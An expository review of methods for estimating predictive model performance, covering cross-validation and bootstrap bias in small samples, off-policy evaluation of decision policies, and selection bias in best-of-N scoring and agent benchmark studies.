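A hospital that refits its model on all the data needs an interval for the refitted model's performance, because the test-set interval applies only to the model fitted on the training split. The ordinary K-fold interval is adequate for a regular learner with many cases per parameter. With fewer cases, nested cross-validation is safer, and the error bootstraps are an alternative for an unpenalised logistic regression.

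A researcher estimating R(n) needs a standard error that includes the training effect, unless the training and scoring losses match. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* proposes computing one by repeating the whole cross-validation on reweighted data. O'Connell and Speiser confirm that this method captures the training terms to first order, but note that it needs thousands of training runs to make its own random error small. The method targets the risk at the training size used in cross-validation, so the bias relative to R(n) remains.

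### When first-order bias spoils coverage

The effect of bias on an interval's coverage depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error. A 90% interval with the right width but the wrong centre has 89% coverage if the bias is a quarter of a standard error, 86% if it is half, 74% if it is one and 36% if it is two.

For least squares with d predictors, the first-order bias of 5-fold cross-validation reaches half a standard error when d is about 2.8√n, which is 28 predictors with 100 cases (about 22 by the exact risk formula) and 283 with 10,000. With ten predictors and 100 cases, the bias is about a fifth of a standard error and lowers coverage by less than one percentage point. The usual problem in such samples is that the interval is too narrow. When Bates and colleagues removed the bias from their simulated least-squares intervals, the intervals still missed too often in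 both directions.

A single split that trains on few cases is more vulnerable to bias. In a logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 predictors, the 80/20 test error averaged 33.3%, while the true error rate of the full-sample procedure was 28.7%. About 16% of the nominal 90% intervals lay entirely above the full-sample model's risk, and 4% entirely below it. In the ten-predictor regression, an interval from a 50/50 split would miss R(100) about 20% of the time, compared with 11% for an 80/20 split. For learners that improve slowly enough, the bias eventually makes K-fold intervals unreliable too.

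Averaging over datasets shrinks the standard error but not the bias. With 5-fold cross-validation on 25 independent datasets like the ten-predictor example, the standard error and the bias are about equal, at 0.034 and 0.033. A 90% interval for R(100) then covers it only about 75% of the time.

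## What comparisons in small samples found

The theory works best for smooth learners with plenty of data. To test the methods on a few dozen cases, or with learners such as decision trees, researchers draw a small sample from a population large enough to measure the model's true error. They apply each method to the sample and compare its estimate with the model's error on the remaining cases. They repeat this hundreds of times to calculate each method's bias and mean squared error.

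### Decision trees and naive Bayes

In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, Kohavi (1995) used more than half a million training runs of C4.5, which grows decision trees, and naive Bayes, which treats the predictors as independent within each class. Six of the datasets were real and a seventh had random labels. Each estimate was averaged over 50 samples and compared with the average accuracy of 500 models trained on samples of the same size, which measures the learning procedure's performance rather than one model's.

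Cross-validation clearly underestimated accuracy with two and five folds, but its estimates were reasonably good with ten and almost unbiased with 20. Kohavi had chosen sample sizes at which accuracy was still rising, so the bias from smaller training sets was easy to see. On one dataset, on vehicles, the accuracy of naive Bayes instead fell by more than 4% as it received more data, so a split would overestimate the accuracy of a deployed model trained on all the data.

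The .632 bootstrap had low variance, and on three datasets almost no bias. But it overestimated the accuracy of C4.5 on the vehicle data by 9.8 percentage points and was far too optimistic on the random labels. It gives 36.8% of its weight to the error on the training cases, which trees can fit closely. Kohavi points out that a module that memorises the training cases could raise the accuracy on them from 0 to 100% without changing any prediction on new cases. The .632 estimate of accuracy would then rise by 36.8 points.

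*Estimating the Accuracy of Learned Concepts* (Bailey and Elkan, 1993) had already contradicted the statisticians who preferred .632, using synthetic data and FOIL, a program that learns logical rules. Leave-one-out had little bias but high variance, while .632 had low variance but a large bias. Efron had found .632 the best method in 1983, but mostly with linear discriminants, which can't memorise their training cases as easily as FOIL can. Neither of the later studies tested .632+, which appeared in 1997.

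Kohavi recommends 10-fold cross-validation, with folds stratified by class, for choosing between models. With two folds, stratification raised the estimated accuracy by 7 points on a soybean dataset and by 2.8 on the vehicle data, reducing the pessimistic bias. However, the experiments measured the bias and variance of accuracy estimates, not how often each method picked the better learner. The recommendation also relies on the bias being similar for all the candidates, which it isn't when one learning curve is much steeper than another.

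Stratification matters most for a learner that depends on the class shares. Kohavi's example uses 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and a rule that always predicts the most common species in its training set. The rule is right for a third of new flowers. But if 100 of the 150 flowers go into training, the most common species there must be the scarcest in the test set, and the average test accuracy is only about 28%. A split is still unbiased on average over datasets, because random samples of 150 flowers usually have unequal numbers of each species, and the offsetting overestimates come from those samples.

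### Thousands of genes and a few dozen patients

*Prediction error estimation* (Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer, 2005) studied a harder problem, in which the analyst first selects a few predictors from thousands of candidates. It applied discriminant analysis, nearest neighbours and classification trees to samples of 40, 80 and 120 cases.

In the small samples, the apparent error and a single split were both seriously biased. Leave-one-out and 10-fold cross-validation had the least bias, and the .632+ bootstrap matched them for most learners but not for linear discriminant analysis. The .632+ bootstrap was also quite biased when the sample was small and the signal was strong, which is unexpected because a strong signal should make estimation easier. Leave-one-out, 5-fold, 10-fold and .632+ had the lowest mean squared errors. The differences between methods shrank as the samples grew.

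The formula for .632+ suggests why. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its 40 training patients, the classes are equally common, and the true error rate is 10%. The no-information rate γ is then 50%. Two things can go wrong:

- **The learning curve is flat.** The out-of-bag error is then also 10%, a fifth of the way from the apparent error to γ. The weight on it is only 0.68, and the estimate is 6.8%, or 3.2 points too low.
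- **The learning curve is steep.** A bootstrap sample of 40 is worth only about 20 patients, and with 20 patients the analyst may miss many of the useful genes. If the out-of-bag error is 20%, its weight is 0.74 and the estimate is 14.8%, or 4.8 points too high.

The estimate puts all its weight on the out-of-bag error only when the model has learned nothing, as with random labels. When the signal is strong, it still puts about a third of its weight on an apparent error of zero.

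The same weighting reduces the variance. In the example, chance in the outcomes of 40 patients gives leave-one-out a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Multiplying this by 0.79, the typical ratio Efron and Tibshirani found for the out-of-bag error, and taking off roughly another quarter for the weighting when the curve is flat gives .632+ a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. With its bias of 3.2 points, its root mean squared error is 4.2, still below leave-one-out's 4.7. So .632+ can have the lower mean squared error even when its estimate is a third too low. In the steep case, its bias alone is about as large as leave-one-out's root mean squared error.

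### Feature selection inside and outside the loop

These results hold only if the analyst selects the genes again on each training set. Suppose an analyst has 40 patients with labels assigned by coin flip and 5,000 genes that are pure noise, and picks the ten genes that best separate the classes in the full dataset. Each of the ten will typically separate the classes by about 1.1 standard deviations by chance. Together they separate the classes almost completely, so cross-validating a classifier on just those genes would give an error rate of a few per cent, even though its true error rate is 50%.

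Selecting genes before splitting the data causes an error far larger than any difference between resampling methods, and none of the methods can detect it. Two studies of similar gene data can therefore reach very different conclusions if one selects genes this way and the other selects them within each training set.

### Cross-validation inside a bootstrap sample

Fu, Carroll and Wang proposed bootstrap cross-validation in 2005 as a less variable alternative to leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst draws many bootstrap samples, cross-validates within each, and averages the results. In *Estimating misclassification error* (2012), Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues tested the method with quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a separate normal distribution to each class.

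They drew 1,000 samples of 20, 50 or 100 cases from a simulated population of 10,000, half in each class. The target was the error rate of the model trained on the full sample, measured on the rest of the population. The table gives their results for 50 cases when the two class variances were equal. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and each estimate averages 250 repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation.

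| Predictors | Distance between classes | True error | 10-fold: bias | 10-fold: root mean squared error | Bootstrap version: bias | Bootstrap version: root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 standard deviation | 30.9 | +0.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3 standard deviations | 7.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1 standard deviation | 38.3 | +0.9 | 7.6 | −10.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 3 standard deviations | 9.7 | +0.7 | 4.6 | −1.6 | 3.6 |

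With one predictor, the two methods are nearly equal. With five predictors and a weak signal, bootstrap cross-validation estimates an error rate of 28% for a classifier whose actual error rate is 38%. This happens because many held-out cases have copies in the training folds, as they do in tuning within a bootstrap sample. A single copy has a lot of influence with five predictors because the classifier estimates 20 quantities per class (five means and 15 variances and covariances) from only about 16 distinct cases per class.

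The last row of the table has the same overfitting problem, but there the biased method has the lower mean squared error. The classes are so far apart that having a copy of a test case in the training data rarely changes its prediction. The bias is therefore only 1.6 points, and the method's lower variance more than offsets it. Increasing the sample to 100 cases also reduced the bias, from −10.8 to −5.7 points with five predictors and the weak signal.

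On data from breast cancer patients, Ounpraseuth and colleagues found the same pattern with samples of 50. The true error rate averaged 23.6%. Ordinary 10-fold cross-validation overestimated it by 0.9 percentage points, and the bootstrap version underestimated it by 5.9. The classifier used five genes chosen beforehand. They acknowledge that this kind of selection is prone to bias, but they were not testing selection. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same five genes, though the error rates don't describe what an analyst would get by searching for genes in 50 patients.

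They also argue that researchers should not score cross-validation against the error of one fitted model, because cross-validation tests different models and the mismatch exaggerates its variance. They would compare each fold's score with the risk of the model tested on that fold. That is reasonable for a study of learning procedures, but a hospital deploying one model is still exposed to the whole error. Changing the target would also remove less of the variance than their argument suggests. With five predictors and the weak signal, chance variation in the outcomes of 50 test cases would alone give a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and the observed figure for 10-fold cross-validation was 7.6.

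### Equal numbers of training runs

A bootstrap estimate with 50 samples needs 50 training runs, while one round of 10-fold cross-validation needs 10. Kim (2009), in *Estimating classification error rate*, considered the usual comparison unfair for this reason and gave about the same amount of computation to .632+, repeated 10-fold cross-validation, and repeated splits with a third of the data held out.

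In these simulations, repeated 10-fold cross-validation did better than the .632+ bootstrap for classifiers that adapt closely to the training sample. But for a pruned decision tree, which has had its weaker branches removed to limit overfitting, Ounpraseuth and colleagues report that .632+ with 50 bootstrap samples had a lower average squared error than five rounds of 10-fold cross-validation, although .632+ was again too optimistic.

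Kim also found that .632+ was biased in large samples as well as small ones. The bias should vanish as n grows for a smooth learner, but it may persist for one that memorises its training cases. In the flat-curve example above, .632+ gives 6.8% instead of 10%, whatever the number of patients.

For the simulation with five predictors, 50 cases and the weak signal, Ounpraseuth and colleagues report separately how much 10-fold cross-validation varies when the same data are reshuffled, so the effect of repetition can be calculated. The root mean squared error is 8.4 points with one round, 7.7 with ten, and about the same with a hundred. Leave-one-out, which takes 50 training runs, has an error of 8.3 points. Ten rounds remove nearly all the noise that shuffling adds, and the remaining error comes from having only 50 cases. This agrees with the advice, which they attribute to Molinaro and colleagues,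 that 10 to 30 rounds are enough for a stable result.

Harrell, who gives the higher figure of about 100 rounds, also reports a simulation that scored each method by its mean squared error against the fitted model's performance on 50,000 fresh subjects. The bootstrap was typically more accurate than a split and than cross-validation with few repeats. The simulation measured performance by R² (the share of variance explained) and the c-index (another name for the AUC when the outcome is yes or no), not by the error rate. In the discriminant example, going from 10 rounds to 100 would reduce the root mean squared error by less than 0.1 points, so an advantage that disappears only after 100 rounds may be very small.

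### Logistic regression and the AUC

The bootstrap does better in studies of logistic regression with a modest number of predictors, where overfitting is limited. In *Internal validation of predictive models*, Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues (2001) fitted models to samples of subjects and measured their true performance on the remaining subjects. Single splits gave estimates that were too pessimistic and highly variable. Cross-validation with 10% held out had low bias and low variability but did not suit every performance measure. They recommended the bootstrap, whose estimates were stable and had little bias. Harrell co-authored this study, so it and his own simulation are not fully independent evidence.

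Cross-validation can estimate the AUC poorly. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias...* (2023) compared ordinary logistic regression with two penalised versions in simulations that included samples of 50 in which a quarter of the cases had the event. Leave-one-out gave AUCs that were much too low, although its estimates of the Brier score were nearly unbiased.

Pooling leave-one-out predictions to compute a single AUC can bias it downward. Suppose 12 of 50 patients have the event, the predictors are useless, and a heavy penalty shrinks every slope to zero. The model then predicts the share of events in its training set, which is 11/49 when the left-out patient has the event and 12/49 otherwise. Every patient with the event therefore ranks below every patient without it, and the pooled AUC is 0 when it should be 0.5. The same shift lowers the AUC of real models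 by less, though the drop is larger when the penalty is heavy. The Brier score hardly changes, because the predictions differ by only 1/49.

For the AUC, the study recommends repeated 5-fold cross-validation, the optimism bootstrap, the .632+ bootstrap, or leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out a pair of patients at a time, one with the event and one without.

### Neural networks and language models

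Small samples are still common. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 cases. They also tested how much precision an analyst gains by repeating a random split, using learners ranging from ridge regression to image networks and language models.

The benefit of using several splits can be measured as a gain, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies that with 20% of the data in each test set, the gain can't exceed 5, however many splits are used. In simulations with 1,000 training cases and 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression and 4.9 for a forest of randomised trees, but 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly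 generated features. In tests on real data, where networks classified tissue images and language models rated reviews, the gain was as high as 11 after only 20 splits.

The approximation in effect treats all models as making the same errors on the same test case. Two neural networks trained on different parts of the data often disagree, so testing a case again provides some new information. Eve and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from K splits,

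gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω),

where ω is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on the same cases. If the correlation is 1, ω is 0.2 and the gain from 200 splits is 4.9. A gain of 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The analyst can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop if it is high, which saves computation when each training run is expensive.

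These gains are not directly comparable with the mean squared errors in the earlier studies. Eve and colleagues compare each score with the risk of the model it tested, much as Ounpraseuth and colleagues had suggested, so the gains exclude differences in quality between trained models. They also keep the training size fixed, so their experiments can't measure the bias relative to a model trained on all the data.

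Repeating the split can change which model looks best. When the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa learned to rate reviews from 3,000 examples, XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher but sometimes failed badly, so BERT had a slightly higher average. A single split correctly ranked BERT first in 24% of runs, and 20 splits did so in 56%. A larger test set did not help, because it can't reveal a training failure that didn't happen on that split.

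*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of learners for tabular data, similarly found that using one validation set instead of cross-validation makes all models look much worse, and favours those that already average several models. The validation data also serve to tune and combine the models, so part of the loss is a real loss of quality and not an error in the estimate.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Setting | Least bias | Least mean squared error |
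|---|---|---|---|
| Kohavi, 1995 | Trees and naive Bayes, seven datasets | 20 or more folds | Not reported; .632 had low variance |
| Steyerberg and colleagues, 2001 | Logistic regression | Bootstrap and 10-fold, both low | Not reported; bootstrap was stable |
| Molinaro and colleagues, 2005 | 40 to 120 cases, features selected from thousands | Leave-one-out and 10-fold | Leave-one-out, 5-fold, 10-fold and .632+ |
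| Kim, 2009 | Highly adaptive classifiers, equal computation | Not .632+ | Repeated 10-fold |
| Kim, 2009 | Pruned tree, equal computation | Not .632+ | .632+ |
| Ounpraseuth and colleagues, 2012 | 50 cases, five predictors, weak signal | Leave-one-out | Repeated 10-fold |
| Ounpraseuth and colleagues, 2012 | 50 cases, five predictors, strong signal | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap cross-validation |
| Harrell, 2017 | R² and c-index, checked on 50,000 subjects | Not reported | Bootstrap |

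In this table, "bootstrap" covers different methods. Steyerberg and Harrell favour the bootstrap for regression models that can't memorise their data. The bad results in the table come from .632 with trees and from cross-validation within bootstrap samples. Efron and Tibshirani found that .632+ did much better than cross-validation in 24 problems, but they compared it mainly with leave-one-out, which can't be repeated to reduce its noise. Ten-fold cross-validation can be repeated, and the repeated version was a stronger competitor in Kim's study.

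Differences in what the studies were estimating explain less of the disagreement. Kohavi compared the estimates with the average performance of models trained on different samples, while most of the others used the performance of the individual model. This choice affects only the mean squared error, since the bias is the same in both cases.

Eve and colleagues tested some of the older findings in a modern setting. Their results support repeating the split even after each case has been tested once, which the old rule treated as enough. They found less support for Kohavi's view that stratification is uniformly better. With balanced classes, stratification made almost no difference for three image networks. It halved the variance of the accuracy for a fourth, which had learned so little that it often predicted nearly the same thing for every image, much like the rule in the iris example.

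They did not test the bootstrap, so the evidence against .632 and .632+ for flexible learners still comes mainly from studies of trees, rule learners and nearest neighbours published between 1993 and 2009. A modern network that fits all its training labels also has an apparent error of zero, and the .632+ formula would apply to it exactly as it does to the classifier in the 40-patient example.

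## Decision policies and AI agents

A decision policy is a rule that chooses an action for each case, such as an operation or a drug. A hospital can check a survival prediction once it knows whether the patient survived, but it can't check a treatment decision that way, because its records show only what happened after the treatment each patient received. If the policy would have chosen a different treatment, the outcome of that treatment is missing from the records.

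An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps. One attempt to improve an agent automatically can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so few developers can afford the fifty training runs of a bootstrap. Developers also try many versions of an agent and report the best score, which is partly due to luck.

Higher scores are usually better for policies and agents, so a flattering bias is positive here, as it is for accuracy.

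### Outcomes nobody observed

The value of a policy is the average outcome if it made every decision. Off-policy evaluation estimates this value from records that another policy produced. Suppose the hospital chose between the operation and the drug by coip flip, so that about half of the 20 test patients received the treatment a new policy would have chosen. Inverse probability weighting counts each of these patients' outcomes twice, counts the others as zero, and divides the total by 20. In general, if the old policy had probability p of choosing the same action as the new policy, the outcome gets a weight of 1/p. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows these probabilities, none of them is zero, and the new policy was developed without using the test patients' data.

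The weighted estimate is also noisy. Suppose 80% of patients would survive under the new policy. If all 20 test patients had followed it, the survival rate would have a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. Weighting raises the standard deviation to 21.9 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 20 lowers it to about 12.6 points but introduces a small bias.

A model can instead predict the missing outcomes. The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. For a patient whose treatment matched the policy's choice, it uses

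m + w(y − m),

where m is the model's prediction for that treatment, y is the actual outcome and w is the weight. For everyone else it uses m alone. With known probabilities, the errors in m cancel on average, and a good model makes the estimate less noisy.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compared six estimators for policies that treat a fixed share of people with the highest predicted benefit. On data with known effects, the typical relative error was about 3% for the model-based and doubly robust estimates and 5.7% for inverse probability weighting. The model-based estimate depended on having a good model. On one of three types of data, a cruder model raised its error from 3.6% to 9.9%, but raised the doubly robust error only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

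Weighting did worst when the old policy had little in common with the new one. Among the least random old policies, its bias exceeded 10% in 8% of settings when the old policy ranked people the same way as the new one, and in 32% when the rankings were unrelated. Estimating the probabilities had a larger effect, raising the share of all settings with a bias above 10% from 6% to between 37% and 63%, though it hardly affected the doubly robust estimates. Errors this large can easily hide a training-size bias. Li simulated the old policies and made them hard to reconstruct, so estimating the probabilities may add less bias with real records.

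### Learning and testing a policy on the same records

A policy learned from a set of records tends to choose actions that happened to turn out well in those records, so evaluating it on the same records gives too high an estimate of its value. Li found that the doubly robust estimate overstated the policy's value by 24% on synthetic data and by 7% on IHDP, a dataset that combines real infants' characteristics with simulated outcomes. Li found no such overstatement on three datasets from randomised trials.

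A common remedy is to cross-fit the outcome model, which means predicting each person's outcome with a model trained on other people. The policy stays the same. In Li's eight problems with known effects, this made the bias 16% to 36% larger. The doubly robust formula shows how that can happen. Suppose a person's outcome was better than expected by an amount ε, and an outcome model trained on that person absorbs a share s of this luck. The person then adds

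sε + w(1 − s)ε = wε − (w − 1)sε

of luck to the total. Since w is greater than 1, the total is smaller when the model has absorbed some of the luck. Cross-fitting sets s to zero. With w = 2 and s = 0.5, it raises the contribution from 1.5ε to 2ε.

The analyst must therefore split the data before learning the policy. Policy-level splitting does this with K-fold cross-validation, learning a new policy for each fold. The table gives each estimate's bias, in units of the outcome, relative to the true value of the policy learned from all the records.

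| Estimate | Synthetic data | IHDP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, same records | +0.181 | +0.237 |
| Same policy, cross-fitted outcome model | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Policy-level splitting | +0.017 | −0.019 |

Splitting reduced the average absolute error by 89% on the synthetic data and 69% on IHDP. Li stresses that the split estimate is still not an unbiased estimate of the full-sample policy's performance, because it measures policies learned from fewer records. Learning from fewer records would normally cause a small negative bias, as on IHDP. The small positive bias on the synthetic data may be noise.

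Splitting reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across the eight problems when the bias was measured against the policies that splitting actually tests. Seven of the problems use the same infants, so the range is weak evidence about other populations.

### When a model supplies the missing outcomes

Splitting can't remove the bias if the model that evaluates the policy is systematically wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the outcomes of actions nobody took. The policy then favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too high, and the evaluation overestimates the same outcomes.

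The usual defence is to learn the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data. This fails if both models make the same error. Suppose a drug lowers survival by 6 points in young patients, raises it by 3 in middle-aged patients and has no effect in old ones, and the three groups are equally large. A straight line fitted to these effects in a very large randomised trial predicts effects of −4, −1 and +2. The policy treats only old patients, and the model predicts a gain of 2 points for each of them when the true gain is zero. A second model trained on other patients from the trial, or on any bootstrap sample, would produce the same line. Inverse probability weighting would correctly estimate the gain as zero.

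Bastani and colleagues prove that the problem can occur even when the model family includes the true model. Flexible models shrink uncertain predictions towards zero to avoid overfitting, and a policy can exploit the resulting errors. Their examples have randomly assigned treatments, accurate and stable models, and separate evaluation data, yet the false gain can be arbitrarily large.

They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with employment as the outcome, so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard model-based method still estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Bootstrapping the models also gave substantial, stable estimates of gains, because resampling varies the models' random errors but leaves their shared systematic errors.

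The simulation doesn't show that the real programmes have no benefit. After Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the developers of two matching algorithms, one team responded with model-free estimates that support its claim of a gain.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that nobody should use model-based evaluation. Li's results are more favorable to it, but in that accuracy comparison the policies came from a separate half of the data, and the models mostly fitted the outcomes well. If the treatment probabilities are known, the doubly robust method is safer because it can benefit from a good model without depending on one.

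### Testing the methods behind A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The test gives only a noisy estimate of the change's true effect, which makes it hard to judge rival methods of analysing such tests. To evaluate these methods at Amazon, Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2026), in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, split the data of each past test in two, apply a method to one part, and compare the result with an independent estimate from the other.

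They show that the resulting score can be unbiased for the method's performance on the smaller part but is generally biased for its performance on the whole test. This bias can be large because the squared error of an estimated effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so an even split doubles it. A prediction model's risk, by contrast, includes noise that no amount of data removes, so a smaller training set adds only a little to the total.

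The bias also affects comparisons. Suppose the true effects vary with variance s², and a full test estimates each effect with error variance v. If both are normally distributed, shrinking the estimates towards the average effect can reduce the mean squared error by a share

v / (s² + v).

When s² equals v, the reduction is 50%. Using half the data doubles v and raises the reduction to 67%, so the split exaggerates the advantage of shrinking.

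On Amazon's tests, a shrinkage method reduced the estimated mean squared error by more than 80%. In this normal model, an 80% reduction on even splits would correspond to a 67% reduction on full tests. That is still a large gain, though Kessler and colleagues found that Amazon's data don't fit the model exactly.

### Repeated splits for offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses past records to learn a policy for a sequence of decisions. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the learning algorithm by repeated random splits. The analyst randomly splits the records in half several times, each time training every candidate algorithm on one half and estimating the value of the resulting policy on the other. The analyst then trains the final policy on all the records, using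 the algorithm with the highest average estimated value.

One experiment simulated the treatment of 1,000 patients with sepsis and compared up to 540 combinations of algorithm and settings. The table gives the true average return of the final policy.

| Selection method | Return |
|---|---|
| 2-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Two random half splits | 2.40 |
| Five random half splits | 6.75 |
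| Best available policy | 7.86 |

Five half splits and 5-fold cross-validation take the same number of training runs. For an ordinary regression, 5-fold cross-validation would be more precise. Nie and colleagues attribute its failure here to the small size of the folds. Good outcomes are rare in the records, so a fifth of the patients may include too few good outcomes to tell a good policy from a bad one.

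Leave-one-out cross-validation fails if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. Each test set contains one patient, so the estimate is wy/w = y, the recorded outcome, whatever policy the analyst is testing.

Retraining on all the records clearly improved most policies, especially when data were scarce. But it left no records for testing the final policy, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no accurate estimate of that policy's value.

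### The best of many candidates

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent on 100 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores averages 57.7%, so a developer who reports it overstates the agent's performance by 7.7 points on average. This selection bias grows with the number of versions tested.

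| Versions tested | Selection bias, 100 tasks | Selection bias, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.8 points | +0.3 points |
| 10 | +7.7 points | +0.8 points |
| 100 | +12.5 points | +1.3 points |

The bias is usually smaller in practice. Versions of one agent often succeed and fail on the same tasks, and luck that all versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the figures in the table fall by about 30%. They fall further if one version is much better than the rest.

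Training on less data makes the score too low by an amount that depends on the learning curve and is typically of order 1/n, while selection bias makes the score too high. The size of the selection bias depends on the number of versions and on the noise in their scores, and that noise shrinks like one over the square root of the number of test tasks.

For example, suppose an agent would score one point higher if its developer used all the tasks to improve it instead of 80% of them, and the developer picks the best of ten versions on 100 held-out tasks. As an estimate for an agent developed on all the tasks, the winner's score is biased down by one point because of the smaller development set and up by as much as 7.7 points because of the selection. These biases need not cancel. Testing the chosen version on new tasks removes the selection bias, but the score is still for an agent developed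 on 80% of the tasks. Developing the agent again on all the tasks gains the extra point but leaves the new agent untested.

### Holding out one score

Language models often use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The judge is often another language model, whose scores vary from one call to the next. Even if the system averages several scores for each answer, the winner's average is too high, because an answer is more likely to win when its scores are high by chance.

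*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proposes a correction that works like leave-one-out cross-validation. If each answer has K scores, the method selects a winner using K − 1 scores per answer and evaluates that winner with its remaining score. It repeats this with each score held out in turn and averages the results.

Suppose two answers differ in true quality by half the standard deviation of the judge's noise, and the judge scores each answer four times. The table shows how far each average is above the mean quality of the two answers, in standard deviations of that noise.

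| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Winner's average score, all four scores reused | 0.350 |
| Estimate with one score held out | 0.115 |
| True quality when selecting on four scores | 0.130 |

Estimating the selected answer's quality from the same scores used to select it overstates that quality by 0.220. Holding one score out for the estimate understates it by 0.015, because selecting on three scores finds the better answer less reliably than selecting on four. The held-out estimate is unbiased for a rule that selects on three scores, just as leave-one-out estimates R(n − 1) instead of R(n).

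Shah and Li prove that K independent scores per answer allow an unbiased estimate of the selected answer's quality for any rule that selects on fewer than K scores. If the rule selects on K or more, no method can give an unbiased estimate without more data or stronger assumptions. One extra score is enough to fix this. The system selects on all K scores and then has the judge score the winner again, and that new score alone is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality.

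A rule that uses fewer scores is usually worse, but not always. In one example, two answers have true qualities of 0 and 0.5, and every score is either one point too high or one point too low. Choosing the answer with the higher average score gives an average quality of 0.375 with one score per answer and 0.344 with two. In such cases the held-out estimate is too high, as it is with a rising learning curve.

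Removing the bias also adds noise. If two answers are equally good and the judge scores each four times, the mean squared error is 0.25 when the scores are reused and 0.36 when one is held out. The biased estimate is better for a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise but not the bias, so with three or more prompts, holding out a score gives the smaller error. A benchmark with hundreds of prompts should use the unbiased method.

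The method depends on the scores being independent. If the judge makes the same mistake about an answer every time, the held-out score repeats the mistake that helped the answer win. In Shah and Li's simulations with a noise standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 between scores of the same answer produced a bias of +0.135. They tested only simulated scores, so it isn't clear how independent real judges' scores are.

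### How agent studies divided their tasks

Developers increasingly use one agent to improve another by rewriting the second agent's harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around a fixed language model. Agent benchmarks often contain only about a hundred tasks, which the developer must divide between guiding the changes, choosing a version and testing that version.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, divided six benchmarks as follows.

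| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, multi-step questions | 50 | 87 | None |
| GPQA, science questions | 98 | None | 100 |
| MATH | 59 | 60 | 486 |
| TAU-Bench Retail, customer service | 100 | 20 | 115 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 46 | 45 | 80 |
| TerminalBench-2, command-line tasks | 89 | None | Same 89 |

On GAIA they had no separate test set, so they used the same 87 tasks to choose an agent version and to report its success rate. The benchmark's official test set is private, and they considered the public tasks too few to split three ways. The starting agent solved 7% of the tasks, and agents from the best method averaged 26%. If eight versions all had a true success rate of 7%, the best would score about 11% by luck. Selection bias can't explain the rise to 26%, but it could account for much of the rise to 13% under one of the weaker methods.

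On GPQA they used no validation set and chose agent versions by training score. This risks picking an overfitted version, but the score on the 100 test questions is still an unbiased estimate of that version's performance. The choice of version is also unreliable on TAU-Bench, because a success rate of 40% on its 20 validation tasks has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A poor choice makes the agent worse but doesn't bias its test score.

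The TerminalBench-2 result has neither protection. Ursekar and colleagues computed the final score on the same 89 tasks that the optimiser had worked on, so it is an apparent success rate. The number of tasks solved rose from 27 to 33 in the best of three runs. One full evaluation cost about $180, which helps to explain why they didn't run more.

A small validation set can be misleading. In one of their MATH runs, the success rate rose from 78% to 92% on the 60 validation problems but showed no such improvement on the 486 test problems.

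In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build prediction models for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Their system randomly divides each competition's labelled data into 80% for training models, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. The agents never see the labels of the last two parts. The system submits the chosen model without retraining it on all the data, so the test score is for the exact model submitted. But because that model was trained on only 80% of the labelled data, its excess risk is 25% larger, by the 1/n formula, than it would be after retraining.

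The hidden evaluation seems to have helped more than that. After 72 hours, the full system ranked on average at the 76th percentile of the leaderboard, compared with the 56th for a version whose agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference more to inconsistent scores and faulty evaluation code than to overfitting, because choosing the final model with the search data worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. A tenth of a Kaggle dataset can contain thousands of cases, so selection bias should be much smaller there than on 20 agent tasks.

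Choosing by the real test score would have improved the result by about four percentile points after 24 hours. Even this gain probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because the highest test score is partly due to luck.

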